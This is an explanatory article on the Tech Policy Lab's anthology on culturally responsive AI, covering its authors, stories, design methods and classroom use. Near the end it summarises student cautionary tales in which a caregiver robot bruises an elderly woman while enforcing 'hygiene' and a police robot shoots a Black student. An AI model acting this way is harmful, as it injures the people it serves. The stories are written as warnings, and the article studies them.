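# "Telling Stories: On Culturally Responsive Artificial Intelligence", the Tech Policy Lab's story collection

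## How the collection came about and who made it

*Telling Stories: On Culturally Responsive Artificial Intelligence* is a collection of 19 short stories about how artificial intelligence (AI) might change life in different cultures. The Tech Policy Lab, a research unit at the University of Washington in Seattle, published it and offers the digital version free. The stories came out of a three-day meeting in August 2018. The contributors are academics, advocates, policy researchers and company staff from five continents. The lab describes all the stories as fiction. UW News, the university's news service, also described them as fiction in *These tales of AI and its effects on future life* (2021) and said they were intended for policymakers, educators, technologists and the general public.

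The bookseller Blackwell's lists the hardback of *Telling Stories* at 87 pages, so the stories average at most four or five pages each. "United States of Brazil", by Dennys Antonialli, fills a single two-page spread, including a closing paragraph headed "Rationale" on the policy concern behind the plot. The Tech Policy Lab reprinted the spread in its *2021 Biennial Report* (2021), where it also described the rest of the volume, which consists of an account of how the participants wrote their stories and a "story toolkit" for teachers who want their students to write their own.

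### The lab and the five editors

Faculty from the University of Washington's School of Law, Information School and Paul G. Allen School of Computer Science & Engineering founded the Tech Policy Lab in 2013. All three fields have a say in running it, and the co-directors rank equally. They aim to close the gap between technologists and policymakers, according to the Tech Policy Lab's *Celebrating 10 Years* (2025). They have deliberately kept the lab small. Batya Friedman, a founding director, explained in the Tech Policy Lab's *Welcome Aylin Caliskan as new TPL co-director* (2024) that the three of them had kept doing research themselves "instead of becoming administrators". The book is an example of this, since all three directors edited it and wrote stories for it.

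Microsoft gave the Tech Policy Lab its founding gift, and later funders include the MacArthur and Hewlett foundations and the National Science Foundation. The lab says it takes private money only as unrestricted gifts, with no promised results. This policy is relevant to the collection because one of its 19 authors, Sue Glueck, worked at Microsoft.

The editors brought rather different things to the job:

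- Ryan Calo is a law professor who studies robotics and the internet. He was earlier a director at Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society.
- Batya Friedman, of the Information School, is associated with value sensitive design, an approach that takes account of human values throughout the design of a technology. Her recent work concerns systems that will unfold over something like a century.
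- Tadayoshi Kohno is a computer security researcher, known for work on the weaknesses of voting machines, cars and medical implants. He had also used fiction before. Kohno began exploring science fiction as a teaching method in 2010, and in 2011 he published a short paper about having his security students write stories.
- Hannah Almeter (now Almeter-Lee) was the lab's program manager.
- Nick Logler was a doctoral candidate at the Information School when the book appeared, according to the school's magazine, iNews (2021). He later became a postdoctoral researcher at the lab and wrote about design that does not put human beings at its center.

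The lab's directors have changed since then. Aylin Caliskan, an associate professor at the Information School who studies how machines learn human biases, became a co-director on January 1, 2024. Friedman, who had planned for some years to wind down her university work, stayed on through that summer to help with the handover and is now co-director emeritus.

Kohno left Seattle for Georgetown University in Washington, D.C., where he started on August 1, 2025. According to Georgetown's *Trailblazing Computer Scientist and Educator Yoshi Kohno Joins Georgetown*, he has a chair in computer science and a research post in the Center for Digital Ethics. He still lists himself as a co-director of the lab. Calo is the only one of the three who still holds posts at both the lab and the University of Washington, whose *Ryan Calo* page lists his joint appointment in law and the Information School.

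### The two summits

The book grew out of a series of meetings that the Tech Policy Lab calls its Global Summits. The first, "Grand Challenges for Tech Policy", was held in July 2016 to get people from different disciplines and countries working together on better technology policy. The lab says the summits usually have 20 to 30 participants and take place every two years, but in its anniversary report it counts only two, those of 2016 and 2018.

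For its second summit, the Tech Policy Lab narrowed the subject to AI and culture. The lab's *Global Summit* (2018), posted that October, gives the fullest description of the event. The lab invited experts in ethics, political science, art, policy and technology from Africa, Asia, Europe and the Americas, and they met at the University of Washington for three days. To explore what cultural responsiveness would mean for AI systems, the participants wrote original stories, each about an AI technology and set within the writer's own culture and point of view.

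The group then worked on the stories together, although the book prints only one name under each title. Over the three days, the participants went through the stories from technical, cultural and policy perspectives. They included engineers, ethicists and policy people, so an author could find out whether the machine in a story was plausible and how a government might deal with it. Each story is individual work that was discussed in a workshop, so a reader should probably not treat any of them as the unprompted view of one culture.

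Three invited artists, also from a range of backgrounds, illustrated the stories. The lab's post did not name them. In the same post, the lab announced that it would publish the stories as an anthology open to everyone.

If the 2018 meeting was of the usual size, most of the people who attended became authors. The lab largely determined who would be in the book by choosing whom to invite, rather than by picking the best 19 from a large number of submissions.

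### What "culturally responsive AI" means

Neither the lab's post on the summit nor the book's web page defines the phrase. On the web page, Calo, Friedman and colleagues introduce *Telling Stories* with a question ("What world—what worlds—will we build with artificial intelligence?") and speak of "rapid, often unilateral technological change". Their complaint, as the word "unilateral" suggests, is that a few companies and countries make the technology and everybody else receives it.

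LIRNEasia's post *Telling Stories* (2021) comes closest to giving a definition. It describes the theme of the 2018 summit as the challenge of "developing and disseminating" AI technologies that "maintain respect for and enhance culture and diversity of worldview". LIRNEasia is a Sri Lankan policy research organization, and Rohan Samarajiva, one of the collection's authors, belongs to it.

That wording covers the spread of a technology as well as its making, so a system could suit the society that built it and still fail the standard somewhere else. Antonialli discusses this problem in his rationale for "United States of Brazil". He suggests that AI may reproduce the values and norms of the place it comes from, and that exporting it could then change how people experience cultural difference. Because countries of the Global North have led the field, he sees particular reason for concern in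 countries like Brazil. The standard also requires both respect and enhancement. A translation program that ignored a minority language would do nothing to enhance its speakers' culture, even if nobody meant any disrespect.

If two groups within one country want opposite things from the same system, or a local custom conflicts with the rights of some of the people who live under it, a designer cannot tell from the phrase which side to take or who should decide. A regulator also could not use it as a test of which products comply.

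This may not have bothered the lab much. Its aim in 2018 was to draw out the idea's implications, and asking two dozen or so people to write from within their own cultures is a reasonable way to do that when nobody has settled the meaning. But the phrase has stayed imprecise. In its 2021 report the lab even printed the book's subtitle as "On Culturally *Responsible* Artificial Intelligence", presumably by mistake.

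### The authors

The table lists all 19 authors with the affiliations that the editors give on the book's page. These affiliations seem to date from around the time of the summit, and some authors have since moved.

| Continent | Author | Affiliation as listed | Story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | Joseph Nkurunziza | Never Again Rwanda, Rwanda | Do We Have the Right Metrics? |
| Africa | Nnenna Nwakanma | World Wide Web Foundation, Côte d'Ivoire | Moussas of the Savanna |
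| Asia | Chinmayi Arun | National Law University, Delhi, India | Watch Them |
| Asia | Jeff Cao | Tencent Research Institute, China | In Search of Robot Love |
| Asia | Amir Rashidi | Center for Human Rights in Iran, Iran | Bug |
| Asia | Rohan Samarajiva | LIRNEasia, Sri Lanka | The Goddess |
| Europe | Joanna Bryson | University of Bath, England | Br'er Rabbit and the Mirror Baby |
| Europe | Sabine Hauert | University of Bristol, England | Lia's AI Future 2036 |
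| Europe | Jeroen van den Hoven | Delft University of Technology, Netherlands | Of Genies and Magic Lamps |
| North America | Darren Byler | University of Washington, United States | Face Changes |
| North America | Ryan Calo | University of Washington, United States | The Box |
| North America | Jack Clark | OpenAI, United States | The Boy Whose Light Went Out |
| North America | Batya Friedman | University of Washington, United States | What Justice |
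| North America | Sue Glueck | Microsoft, United States | True Love? |
| North America | Ian Kerr | University of Ottawa, Canada | With the Lights Out, It's Less Dangerous |
| North America | Tadayoshi Kohno | University of Washington, United States | Lost Knowledge? Forbidden Knowledge? |
| North America | Lisa Nathan | University of British Columbia, Canada | Language Matters |
| South America | Dennys Antonialli | InternetLab, Brazil | United States of Brazil |
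| South America | Alejandro Hevia | University of Chile, Chile | A Well-Meaning Robot |

The 19 authors span five continents, as the lab says, but unevenly. Six have an affiliation in the United States, two each in England and Canada, and one each in nine other countries. North America and Europe together account for 11 authors, and Africa and South America for two each. Four authors are from the host university.

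The group is even narrower by type of employer. Eleven work at universities, three work for technology companies (Microsoft, OpenAI and the Chinese firm Tencent), and the other five belong to think tanks, foundations and human rights groups. They deal with technology or public policy for a living. At least one of them, van den Hoven, already knew the lab, having given one of its public lectures in 2014.

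An author's affiliation is a crude guide to their culture. Antonialli, listed under Brazil, has lived and studied in the United States and Germany, and an author employed in Seattle may know another part of the world very well. Still, the count shows how thinly the collection covers any one place. A single story from Rwanda or Iran can offer one informed person's view from there. That is much more than most AI policy documents of the time had, but far too little to show what Rwandans or Iranians want.

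Jack Clark's professional position has changed more than any other author's. He was policy director of OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models (AI for Good, *Commissioner — Jack Clark*). He contributed to a book about unilateral technological change and now helps lead a company at the front of that change. In March 2026 he handed over Anthropic's policy work to run The Anthropic Institute, a new arm of the company. According to TIME's *Jack Clark* (2026), the institute's task is to share what Anthropic knows so that the world can prepare for the shocks many of Anthropic's employees expect from AI. Joanna Bryson has moved from Bath to Berlin, where Bryson (2025) gives her address as the Hertie School.

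### When the book came out

The lab originally promised the book for spring 2019, but different sources date it to 2020, 2021 and 2022. The pandemic began a year after the promised date, so it cannot have caused the initial delay, though it may have slowed the last stages.

The lab's anniversary timeline dates *Telling Stories* to 2020, and Kohno gives the same year for his work as co-editor. Blackwell's lists January 1, 2020, which looks like the placeholder booksellers use when they know only the year. But the public heard of the book in 2021. The UW News announcement appeared on the lab's site on March 27, LIRNEasia posted its notice in May, and *iNews* listed the collection as new. At the end of 2021, the lab reported that it was still "in the process of distributing" copies. The university's law library later catalogued the book with a 2022 date, crediting Calo, Friedman and colleagues.

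The library's record has the same ISBN as the hardback that Blackwell's lists as a 2020 first edition, so the library's date does not indicate a second edition. Most likely, the lab finished the book in 2020 and released it early the next year, and the library added it to its online collection later. If so, 2020 is the year to cite, and the public announcement came about two and a half years after the summit.

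## What the stories imagine

UW News highlighted three of the book's 19 stories when it announced the collection in 2021. In one, a young man in a camp for the "digitally unsafe" learns to keep his face blank in front of cameras. In another, an elderly victim wins justice from machine judges and feels empty afterwards. In the third, a karate class taught by AI slowly loses its human element.

The camp story is probably Darren Byler's "Face Changes", the court story Batya Friedman's "What Justice", and the karate story Tadayoshi Kohno's "Lost Knowledge? Forbidden Knowledge?". If so, all three are by University of Washington authors. A university's news service has an obvious reason to choose its own authors' stories, but these three are a poor guide to the stories by authors from Africa, Asia and South America. The Tech Policy Lab lists a wider range of themes for the collection: love, time,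 justice, identity, language, trust and knowledge.

### The camp for the "digitally unsafe"

The camp has a close counterpart in Xinjiang, the region of northwest China where the authorities have detained large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims. The New Lines Institute's *The Global Implications of Re-education Technologies in Northwest China* describes how people there were labelled. Police contractors searched phones and other devices with AI tools that recover data automatically. State workers and automated systems fed the results into a region-wide database, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. The authorities used the database and material from interrogations to decide which Muslims were "unsafe" and should be detained.

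Very bright lights stayed on in the camps' cells all the time. Former detainees from across the region told the institute's interviewer that they could never block the cameras' view of their faces. The camps were already running when the authors met in August 2018, so this story needed much less invention than one about robot judges.

A blank face would be most useful against a camera that looks for emotion. Dazed's *China is reportedly testing AI emotion detection software on Uyghurs* describes such a system, which displays its readings of people as pie charts. In one example, the software put most of the people tested in a "red zone", meaning it rated them as scared or anxious. Sophie Richardson, then China director of Human Rights Watch, objected that people under enormous pressure are understandably nervous, and that this "is taken as an indication of guilt".

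Scientists disagree about whether AI can identify emotions at all, so the software may misread the face. It may also read fear correctly, and officials may then wrongly take the fear as a sign of guilt. Better software would fix the misreading but not the false inference, and it might make the inference worse because officials would trust the chart more.

Keeping a blank face is a sensible defense in either case, because it gives the software little to analyze. But the camera never switches off, so a man who has trained himself to show it nothing has also had to stop showing anything to the people around him. An accuracy test wouldn't measure this harm, because the system has changed how he behaves even if it has never classified him correctly.

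A law requiring emotion-reading software to reach some level of accuracy would therefore miss most of the problem. Lawmakers could more usefully ask whether anyone should be allowed to use it on people who cannot leave. The European Union's AI Act goes some way in this direction by banning emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons, but the ban does not cover policing. Designers have fewer options, because making the product work better in a camp like this one mostly helps the people running the camp.

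### The machine judges

The victim in the court story wins, so the usual complaint about AI in the courts, that a biased or mistaken system will decide against the wrong person, doesn't apply. There are at least three other possible explanations for the emptiness.

The victim may have wanted to be heard by a person. Legal theorists disagree about whether taking part in a proceeding has value beyond helping the court reach the right result. If it has none, the victim has received everything a court owes, and the emptiness is sad but not the system's fault. If it does, a court that reaches the right verdict without really hearing anyone has not done all of its job.

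It may also matter who gives the verdict. A human judge who finds a defendant guilty is also telling the victim, as a fellow member of their society, that what happened to them was wrong. It is hard to see how a machine could do that on society's behalf, however good its reasoning.

The third explanation is that a verdict cannot undo the harm, whether it comes from an AI or a human judge. People who win in human courts often feel empty too. Before blaming the machines, one would want evidence that the same victim would feel better if a human judge gave the same verdict. A short story can't rule out this explanation, even if it makes the first two vivid.

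Paar (2026), a legal scholar, takes up the same issue in *Justice Not Found*. AI can now present the facts of a case, summarize the evidence, state the law and offer an opinion, all in the manner of a judge. Paar argues that it still can't take over a judge's role, because judging involves more than producing such text. In the court story, by contrast, the machines do deliver justice, and the victim still loses something. AI has become far more capable since 2018, which weakens any objection that rests on machines being bad at legal reasoning, but the story's objection applies even when the machine's verdict is right.

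There are reasonable arguments for machine judges, though. Human courts are slow and expensive, and an elderly victim may not live to see the end of a long trial. Legal scholars also distinguish between justice as applying rules uniformly and justice as making a moral judgment about each case. AI is attractive for the first kind because it is efficient and at least looks impartial. A legislature that cares about both kinds of justice could let machines settle routine disputes and keep human judges for serious crimes, or it could let victims choose.

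It could also let the machine decide and require a person to hear the victim and deliver the verdict. Whether that would be enough depends on what the victim needed from a person. If the victim mainly needed someone to listen and acknowledge the wrong, an official might do that. If the victim needed someone to weigh the case and take responsibility for the decision, an official reading out a machine's conclusion would be a poor substitute. Giving the machine a kind voice seems even worse, because it would imitate an acknowledgement that nobody had given.

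### The karate class

In the karate story, as UW News summarizes it, people go to a class taught by an AI. Nobody is locked up or has a legal case to win. The loss is also gradual, which makes it hard to notice. Each lesson can be about as good as the last, so no single lesson gives students a reason to complain.

An AI karate teacher could do much of the job well. Students practice set sequences of movements, and a system with cameras could correct a stance many times, by the same standard for every student. But a human teacher also decides when a student is ready for a dangerous technique, shows how to treat a weaker partner, and passes on habits of respect that perhaps nobody has written down. If students stop learning these things from people, eventually fewer people will be able to teach them, and a school could not easily go back to human instruction even if everyone wanted to.

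Karate's own history supports an argument on the other side. Karate developed in the Ryukyu Kingdom, in what is now Okinawa. When Japan formally annexed the kingdom in 1879, the warrior class that had passed down the art lost its privileges, and karate was in danger of dying out. It recovered after 1905, when schools in Okinawa began to teach it, and Gichin Funakoshi later introduced it to mainland Japan. Teaching it to classes of schoolchildren was a large change, and a traditionalist of the time could have written a similar story about the loss of the old relationship between master and pupil. But without the schools, karate might not have survived.

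So changing a tradition isn't enough to condemn a new method. But the AI class seems to differ in who is left to judge the change. The Okinawan schools still had human teachers, who could argue about what to keep and adjust their lessons. If the AI replaces the teachers altogether, it also removes the people best placed to notice that something is missing.

Before building an AI karate teacher, a designer could ask teachers and students which parts of a class matter to them, including the parts that look inefficient. The designer might then build a tool that corrects stances between lessons and leaves the class to a person. Lawmakers can do less. Adults choose to attend, so banning AI karate lessons would be absurd. The most lawmakers could sensibly do is probably fund human teachers, as many governments already fund traditional arts.

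### Harm from systems that work

In the court and the karate class, the AI does what its buyers presumably wanted. The victim gets a favorable verdict, and the students get lessons. The camp's emotion-reading software may not work, but the cameras would put pressure on the young man either way. The AI judges and karate teacher could pass an audit for errors or bias, and a better score would not restore what the people in the stories have lost.

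One could object that these systems do fail, and that their makers have defined success too narrowly. If the purpose of a karate class includes the bond between teacher and student, then an AI that teaches only the movements is bad at teaching karate. This is mostly a dispute about words, but it does show that somebody has to decide what a court or a class is for before anyone can test whether a machine serves that purpose. The engineers who write the tests often don't know what the purpose is.

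Culture plays a different part in each story. It is most central to the karate class, where a cultural practice is at risk. In Xinjiang, religion and ethnicity largely determine whom the authorities watch, but the treatment would be just as wrong if they chose people at random. The court story could take place almost anywhere, though what victims expect from a court varies a good deal between societies. In Rwanda's gacaca courts, which tried suspects in the 1994 genocide, survivors could confront the accused in front of their neighbors and locally elected lay judges. Replacing those judges with machines would take more from victims than it would in a system where their part is mainly paperwork.

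None of the three plots, at least in outline, depends on one society imposing its technology on another. Yet the Northwest Science Writers Association presented the book this way when it advertised an online event in March 2021, saying that new technologies "often export the assumptions, experiences, and values of their developers" to people with different world views. Dennys Antonialli's worry about imported AI in "United States of Brazil" fits this description much better. There, culture causes the conflict, and a designer would have to test a system again in each new country, with people who live there.

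Cultures have always borrowed from each other, and the collection's titles include examples. Joanna Bryson, listed under England, took the name of Br'er Rabbit, the trickster of African American folktales. Jeroen van den Hoven, listed under the Netherlands, used the genie and the magic lamp, which reached Europe through the *Arabian Nights*. But a writer who borrows a character knows it is borrowed and can change it, while someone who uses an imported AI system may not know which of its behaviors came from abroad and usually can't change them.

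All three plots are about loss, although the lab promises "hesitation and wonder". That may well reflect the choice of examples, since unhappy endings make better publicity than stories about helpful machines. The standard that LIRNEasia reported from the 2018 summit, AI that respects and enhances a culture, also allows for happier stories. Even the karate class could have been one. In a town with no karate teacher, an AI could bring new people into the tradition by teaching beginners and then putting them in touch with an experienced human teacher elsewhere.

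## How storytelling compares with the lab's other methods

By the 2018 summit, the Tech Policy Lab already had several ways to study how technology affects people, including two decks of cards and a procedure for getting comments on draft policies. In its post about the summit, the lab gave four reasons for using stories too. Stories engage readers with different ideas and prompt discussion. They last across time, generations and audiences. They can also coexist when their messages conflict, as "out of sight, out of mind" and "absence makes the heart grow fonder" do.

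### The case for stories

Stories probably engage more readers than policy papers. But a reader can be absorbed in a story about something that will never happen, and a story about one unhappy character doesn't show whether the harm would reach ten people or ten million.

The claim that stories last is weaker. Two contributors borrowed Br'er Rabbit and the genie, which are still remembered, but far more tales have been forgotten. Policy documents can last too. Washington State's Supreme Court adopted principles for the use of technology in its courts in December 2004, according to the Public Sphere Project, and more than a decade later the state was revising them rather than starting again. Stories may still be easier to share across audiences, since following a folktale doesn't require legal training.

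Whether a discussion is useful depends on who takes part and what happens afterwards. A class could debate machine judges, for example, and the people who design or regulate such systems might never hear about it.

The most interesting point is that stories, like the two proverbs, can carry conflicting messages. The proverbs coexist because neither is a general law, and people quote whichever fits the situation. One story might show a victim who feels empty after machines judge the case, and another might show a machine freeing a prisoner whom a tired human judge would have kept in prison. Both could be true to life, and a reader would learn more from the pair than from either alone.

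A legislature has to decide whether the machines may judge. A policy paper can report that some people would feel watched by augmented reality glasses and others would feel safer wearing them, but a rule must either require the glasses to switch off in public toilets or not. Storytelling's tolerance for contradiction helps early on, while people are working out what is at stake, but it doesn't help them make the choice.

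Friedman and her colleagues have a separate method for choosing among design options, called value dams and flows. Designers first drop any option to which even a small share of the people affected strongly object, then favor the remaining options that many people like. Friedman, Hendry and Borning (2017), in *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods*, put the threshold for dropping an option at roughly 7 to 10 percent but call the right figure an open question. Such a low threshold protects minorities but also lets a small group block something that most people need.

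### Value sensitive design and its tools

Value dams and flows is one of 14 methods in that survey. The methods belong to value sensitive design, an approach that dates from the 1990s. Friedman and colleagues count anything that matters to people in life as a value, though they concentrate on moral concerns. Designers work out what the relevant values mean, study the people concerned, and examine the technology, going back and forth between the three. They consider both direct stakeholders, who use a system, and indirect stakeholders, who are affected by it but may never use it. Friedman gives an example of an indirect stakeholder in *What Are We Building, and Why?* (Hendrix, 2023). If software lists patients waiting for an organ alphabetically, and staff stop at the first match, a patient whose name begins with Z is worse off despite never having seen the software. Friedman also treats policy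 as a form of technology, so that people can design a rule and a machine together.

The method closest to the collection is the value scenario, a short narrative about what a technology might do to people and their values. Lisa Nathan, who wrote "Language Matters" for the book, introduced it with colleagues in 2007. She, Friedman and three others developed the idea in a 2008 conference paper, *Envisioning Systemic Effects on Persons and Society Throughout Interactive System Design*. Ordinary design scenarios follow one user and one feature, while value scenarios also cover indirect stakeholders, widespread use, and effects that take years to appear.

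One team of researchers wrote some 20 value scenarios about phone apps for monitoring teenagers. In the one that Friedman and colleagues reprint, a father, Paul, trusts his 14-year-old son, Ben, until a coworker tells him that only negligent parents do without a tracking app. Paul secretly installs one. The app works, and Ben turns out to have been honest. Paul also learns a good deal about Ben's best friend and wonders whether he is spying on the friend too. Then Ben catches his father looking and throws the phone away, and their relationship never quite recovers.

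Like the karate class story, this one describes harm from a system that works as intended. But the researchers wrote it to explore the problem before interviewing parents and teenagers, who could then tell them where they had guessed wrong. The summit's participants discussed and revised their stories, but did not write them to prepare for a study.

The two card decks produce questions instead of plots. *Envisioning Cards* (Friedman, Nathan and colleagues, 2024) combines 32 cards from 2011 with a 2018 set about problems that outlast a human life. The new deck has 42 cards in five suits: stakeholders, time, values, pervasiveness and multi-lifespan. Each card has a picture on one side and a design activity on the other. UXP2's *Envisioning Cards* describes a typical session, in which a team draws a card at random, works on its activity, and draws another after making some progress. According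 to the Value Sensitive Design Lab's *About VSD*, people in East Africa have used the cards to help design national health care systems.

*The Security Cards* (Denning, Friedman and Kohno, 2013) is a set of cards for thinking about attacks on a system. The cards are sorted into four dimensions: an adversary's motivations, resources and methods, and the human impact of an attack. Groups of three to five people choose a system, rank the cards in each dimension by relevance and risk, and explain their ranking. By the end they may have a particular attacker in mind. The human impact cards cover relationships, emotional wellbeing and the biosphere, which an engineer listing ways to steal a password might not consider.

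Data statements, which the linguist Emily Bender and Friedman proposed in 2018, are more like labels. They describe a dataset's contents so that developers can judge which people and uses the resulting software will suit. Someone buying a courtroom transcription system, for example, would want to know whose speech its makers had collected. The lab published the third version of its data statement format in 2024.

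### Diverse Voices and its results

The lab developed Diverse Voices in 2015 to improve technology policy documents before publication. It relies on "experiential experts", people who know a situation from living in it or from close contact with those who do. It works as follows:

1. Two facilitators choose a polished draft whose author is willing to change it.
2. They list the groups that the technology would affect and pick at least three, favoring those with a lot at stake and little chance of being heard otherwise.
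3. They recruit at least three people for each group. At least one must have lived the experience, and the others may be relatives or advocates. Everyone gets the draft two weeks ahead.
4. Each group meets separately for 90 minutes. The facilitators show video clips and cartoons of the technology, ask for first impressions, and then spend about an hour on the draft's wording.
5. The facilitators sort the comments into themes and send the author a memo that ties each point to particular pages.
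6. The panelists see the revised document before publication and can object if a problem remains.

A panel takes each facilitator about 40 hours, mostly for recruiting and for writing up the results.

The lab first tried this on its own 20-page white paper about augmented reality, which overlays digital information on the physical world. It held panels on disability, prison and women. The paper had defined the technology as adding information to the senses, but the disability panel pointed out that a headset giving audio directions to a blind person replaces a sense. This could matter in law, because a government might reasonably restrict a luxury to protect privacy, but a device that replaces a sense could count as assistive technology under US disability law. The lab changed the definition. It also added the women panelists' view that hands-free directions would make them feel safer. The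 authors and facilitators had expected them to worry about being watched.

The panels also missed risks. After Pokémon Go came out, Ryan Calo, the paper's lead author, noted that nobody had foreseen the risk to young men of color who walk around unfamiliar places at night pointing a phone at things. He suggested always considering a panel on race.

The second test used a 46-page strategy document on automated driving by Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina. The panels were made up of young people, people who don't drive, and people with extremely low incomes, or those who worked with them. To encourage automated vehicles, Smith proposed measures that included raising fuel taxes and minimum insurance. A panelist with two small children said she could not shop for groceries by bus and would drive unregistered and uninsured under such rules. Smith found the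 comments valuable but still thought driving was too cheap, and he made few or no changes.

These results reflect the authors' incentives as much as the method. The white paper's authors included Friedman and Lassana Magassa, who helped to develop Diverse Voices, so they had every reason to act on its findings. Smith had less reason to do so, as an outsider with a position to defend.

Washington's court principles were a better test. The state's Access to Justice officials were revising them and asked the lab for help. Magassa and Friedman ran panels of legal professionals, current and former prisoners, immigrants, and rural residents. Recruiting took 10 hours for the legal professionals, 15 for the prisoners and former prisoners, 20 for the immigrants, and 30 for the rural residents, according to extracts from their 2024 paper in Legal Ruralism's *Rural Legal Scholarship* (2024). The rural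 panel disliked the draft's focus on "high-tech" and suggested "high-touch" in response. Its members also worried that poor translation could leave people with inaccurate representation in court, or none. The state Supreme Court adopted the revised principles, which include two new ones on human touch and language access.

Four small panels found gaps this large in the original principles, even though about 200 people and organizations had contributed to them over three and a half years. This may be partly because courts had changed a great deal since 2004. Anyone can compare the old principles with the new ones to see the two gaps the panels filled, but it is much harder to show that a story changed a legislator's mind.

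The lab has also used the method outside government. In 2019, it worked with the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition that includes AI companies, to hold three panels in Seattle on a draft report about documenting machine learning systems.

### An illustration: automated judging

Suppose a state drafts a bill that would let software decide small disputes between landlords and tenants, with a right of appeal to a human judge. The bill and the results below are invented to show how the methods differ.

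A story like the one about the elderly victim would raise the question of whether winning is enough, which the drafters may not have considered. But they would not learn from the story how many tenants would feel that way or what to write in the bill.

A Diverse Voices panel of tenants would review the text. Someone might notice that tenants can appeal only online, within ten days, although a person who has just lost a home may have lost internet access too. The memo would cite the page, and the drafters could add a paper form and a longer deadline.

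With the Security Cards, a group of court technologists might combine "Money", "Time" and "Processes". The "Processes" card has a question about how an adversary could exploit "technical or bureaucratic processes" (Denning, Friedman and Kohno, 2013, *Security and Privacy Threat Discovery Cards*). The group might imagine a large landlord who files thousands of claims with slightly different wording until he learns what the software favors. The court could then limit bulk filing and look for suspicious patterns. An Envisioning Cards session about time might raise the possibility that, after 30 years of automated rulings, the state will have few judges with enough experience to hear the appeals.

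People using the Security Cards could miss the victim's emptiness in the court story. The card on emotional wellbeing directs them toward harm from breaches, altered data and systems that stop working, but nothing has gone wrong in the story. A panel could well notice the emptiness. A rural panelist in Washington said, "People need to be heard to feel justice", which is close to the story's concern. That remark had the advantage of reaching people who were revising a document at the time.

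The methods also suit different stages. A state could use stories and Envisioning Cards before drafting anything, then the Security Cards once it has a system in mind. Diverse Voices needs a nearly finished draft. By then, it may be hard to reopen the most basic choice, whether to have machine judges at all. Smith's panelists had this problem when they questioned whether governments should promote automated driving, which he considered outside the scope of his paper.

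### Who speaks for a culture?

*Telling Stories* collects work by writers the lab invited, most of them academics, whereas Diverse Voices facilitators look for people whom a policy would affect. If the book's purpose is to learn how AI might change life in a culture, the lab seems to have invited the wrong people.

The contrast is less sharp than it looks. The rural panel in Washington consisted of a family lawyer, a city attorney and a legal assistant. The prison panel on augmented reality had one former prisoner, a prison teacher whose parent had been imprisoned, and a lawyer. Panelists have less control over their words than the book's contributors do, because facilitators decide which comments go into the memo and the document's author can ignore those comments. The panels described here dealt with American documents, while the book has contributors from a dozen countries.

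But a panel can manage with fewer people because its claims are narrower. One blind person is enough to show that a definition leaves out blind people, but a reader who knows little about Sri Lanka may take the book's one story from there as the view of the whole country. The Tech Policy Lab says that fiction can help policymakers "legitimate stakeholders and their concerns", but using fiction this way is risky when the stakeholders did not write it.

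In a 2011 study that Friedman and colleagues describe, researchers asked homeless young people to write value scenarios about how a cell phone might keep them safe. One wrote about recording police officers who harassed him. Another pointed out that a woman hitchhiking with a phone at her ear is less likely to attract a "weirdo". A third rejected the premise, because someone who calls the police about a crime "might get beat up later for snitching". A professional writing on their behalf could easily have missed that risk. In a later study, homeless young people, service providers and police officers designed phones for the same purpose, then chose from 11 of these scenarios and reconsidered their designs.

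So the objection is a valid criticism of whom the lab invited, but not of storytelling as a method. A second collection could again include contributors from many countries and have each of them gather stories from people who would live with the technology.

### Later fiction and radio

In the lab's later narrative projects, unlike in *Telling Stories*, its own directors did most of the storytelling. In 2021, Tadayoshi Kohno published *Our Reality*, a novella about racism and technology in a highly digital future. It is closer to a teaching tool than *Telling Stories* is, since it includes "Questions for Readers" and has a companion document on the research behind it.

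Kohno has kept writing fiction, much of it for the magazine *IEEE Security & Privacy*. In one 2022 story, a medieval shopkeeper enchants his shoes so that they follow customers who handled them without buying, much as online advertisements do. In a 2023 story, a jury has to decide whether an AI has led a good life, a reversal of the situation of the machine judges. "Forgotten Memories", from early 2026, is about AI companions, digital twins and terms of service.

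In "On the Steppe", a radio show that began in 2021, Friedman and Don Ashford, program manager of the station KTRT in Washington's Methow Valley, talk about how people and technology shape each other.

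## How the book has been used and what later studies show

The Tech Policy Lab says it shared *Telling Stories* with many members of Congress, leaders of technology companies and nonprofits, and scholars. In its account of the book, the lab doesn't say how many copies it shared or name any decision the stories influenced. It is more specific about its other work, linking its 2014 paper proposing a federal robotics commission to a national AI advisory committee that began work in 2022, and saying that its augmented reality white paper led to Senate testimony by one of its directors. If a legislator had acted on one of the stories, the lab would probably have mentioned it. But fiction can influence people who never cite it, so the stories may have had effects that nobody could trace.

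Batya Friedman, Ryan Calo and Nnenna Nwakanma read their stories from the book at a Northwest Science Writers Association event and discussed what had inspired them. The Tech Policy Lab offers a video of the event.

The book seems to have no independent reviews, and few if any scholars have cited it. The notice from LIRNEasia, where one of the authors works, mostly repeats the lab's description. The book had no commercial press to publicize it, which may partly explain the lack of reviews and citations.

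### A college writing class

The best-documented use of the book is in a Writing 122 class at Lane Community College in Oregon. The college's *Culturally Responsive AI in a Writing Class* reports that students read stories from the collection and then wrote "cautionary tales" about what people would gain and lose if AI spread everywhere. Each story in the resulting booklet, *Cautionary Tales* (Adams, Adrian and colleagues), comes with a reflection. Some students organized theirs around the story's values, its audience, the AI's intended and unintended uses, and the policy implications, much as Dennys Antonialli did in the "Rationale" to his own story.

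Twelve students shared their work. In "Wired to Care", by an anonymous student, a family buys a robot caregiver called Cara for a grandmother with Parkinson's disease and dementia. Cara listens patiently to the same stories again and again. Then the granddaughter finds bruises, and the security footage shows Cara dragging her grandmother to the bathroom while repeating, "Care is required. Hygiene is mandatory." The student works in healthcare and helps manage the care of her own grandmother, who has the same two illnesses. Unlike most of the book's writers, she would qualify as an experiential expert on a Diverse Voices panel.

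Jasmine Zecchini set her story "First Responder AI" in Oakland in 2060. A police robot shoots a Black college student because he matches the description of a murder suspect: "Black male, medium to large build. Age 20-40." The robot handcuffs his friend, a nurse, when she tries to treat him. Another friend finally reaches a human dispatcher, who refuses to send human officers because the scene sounds too hostile.

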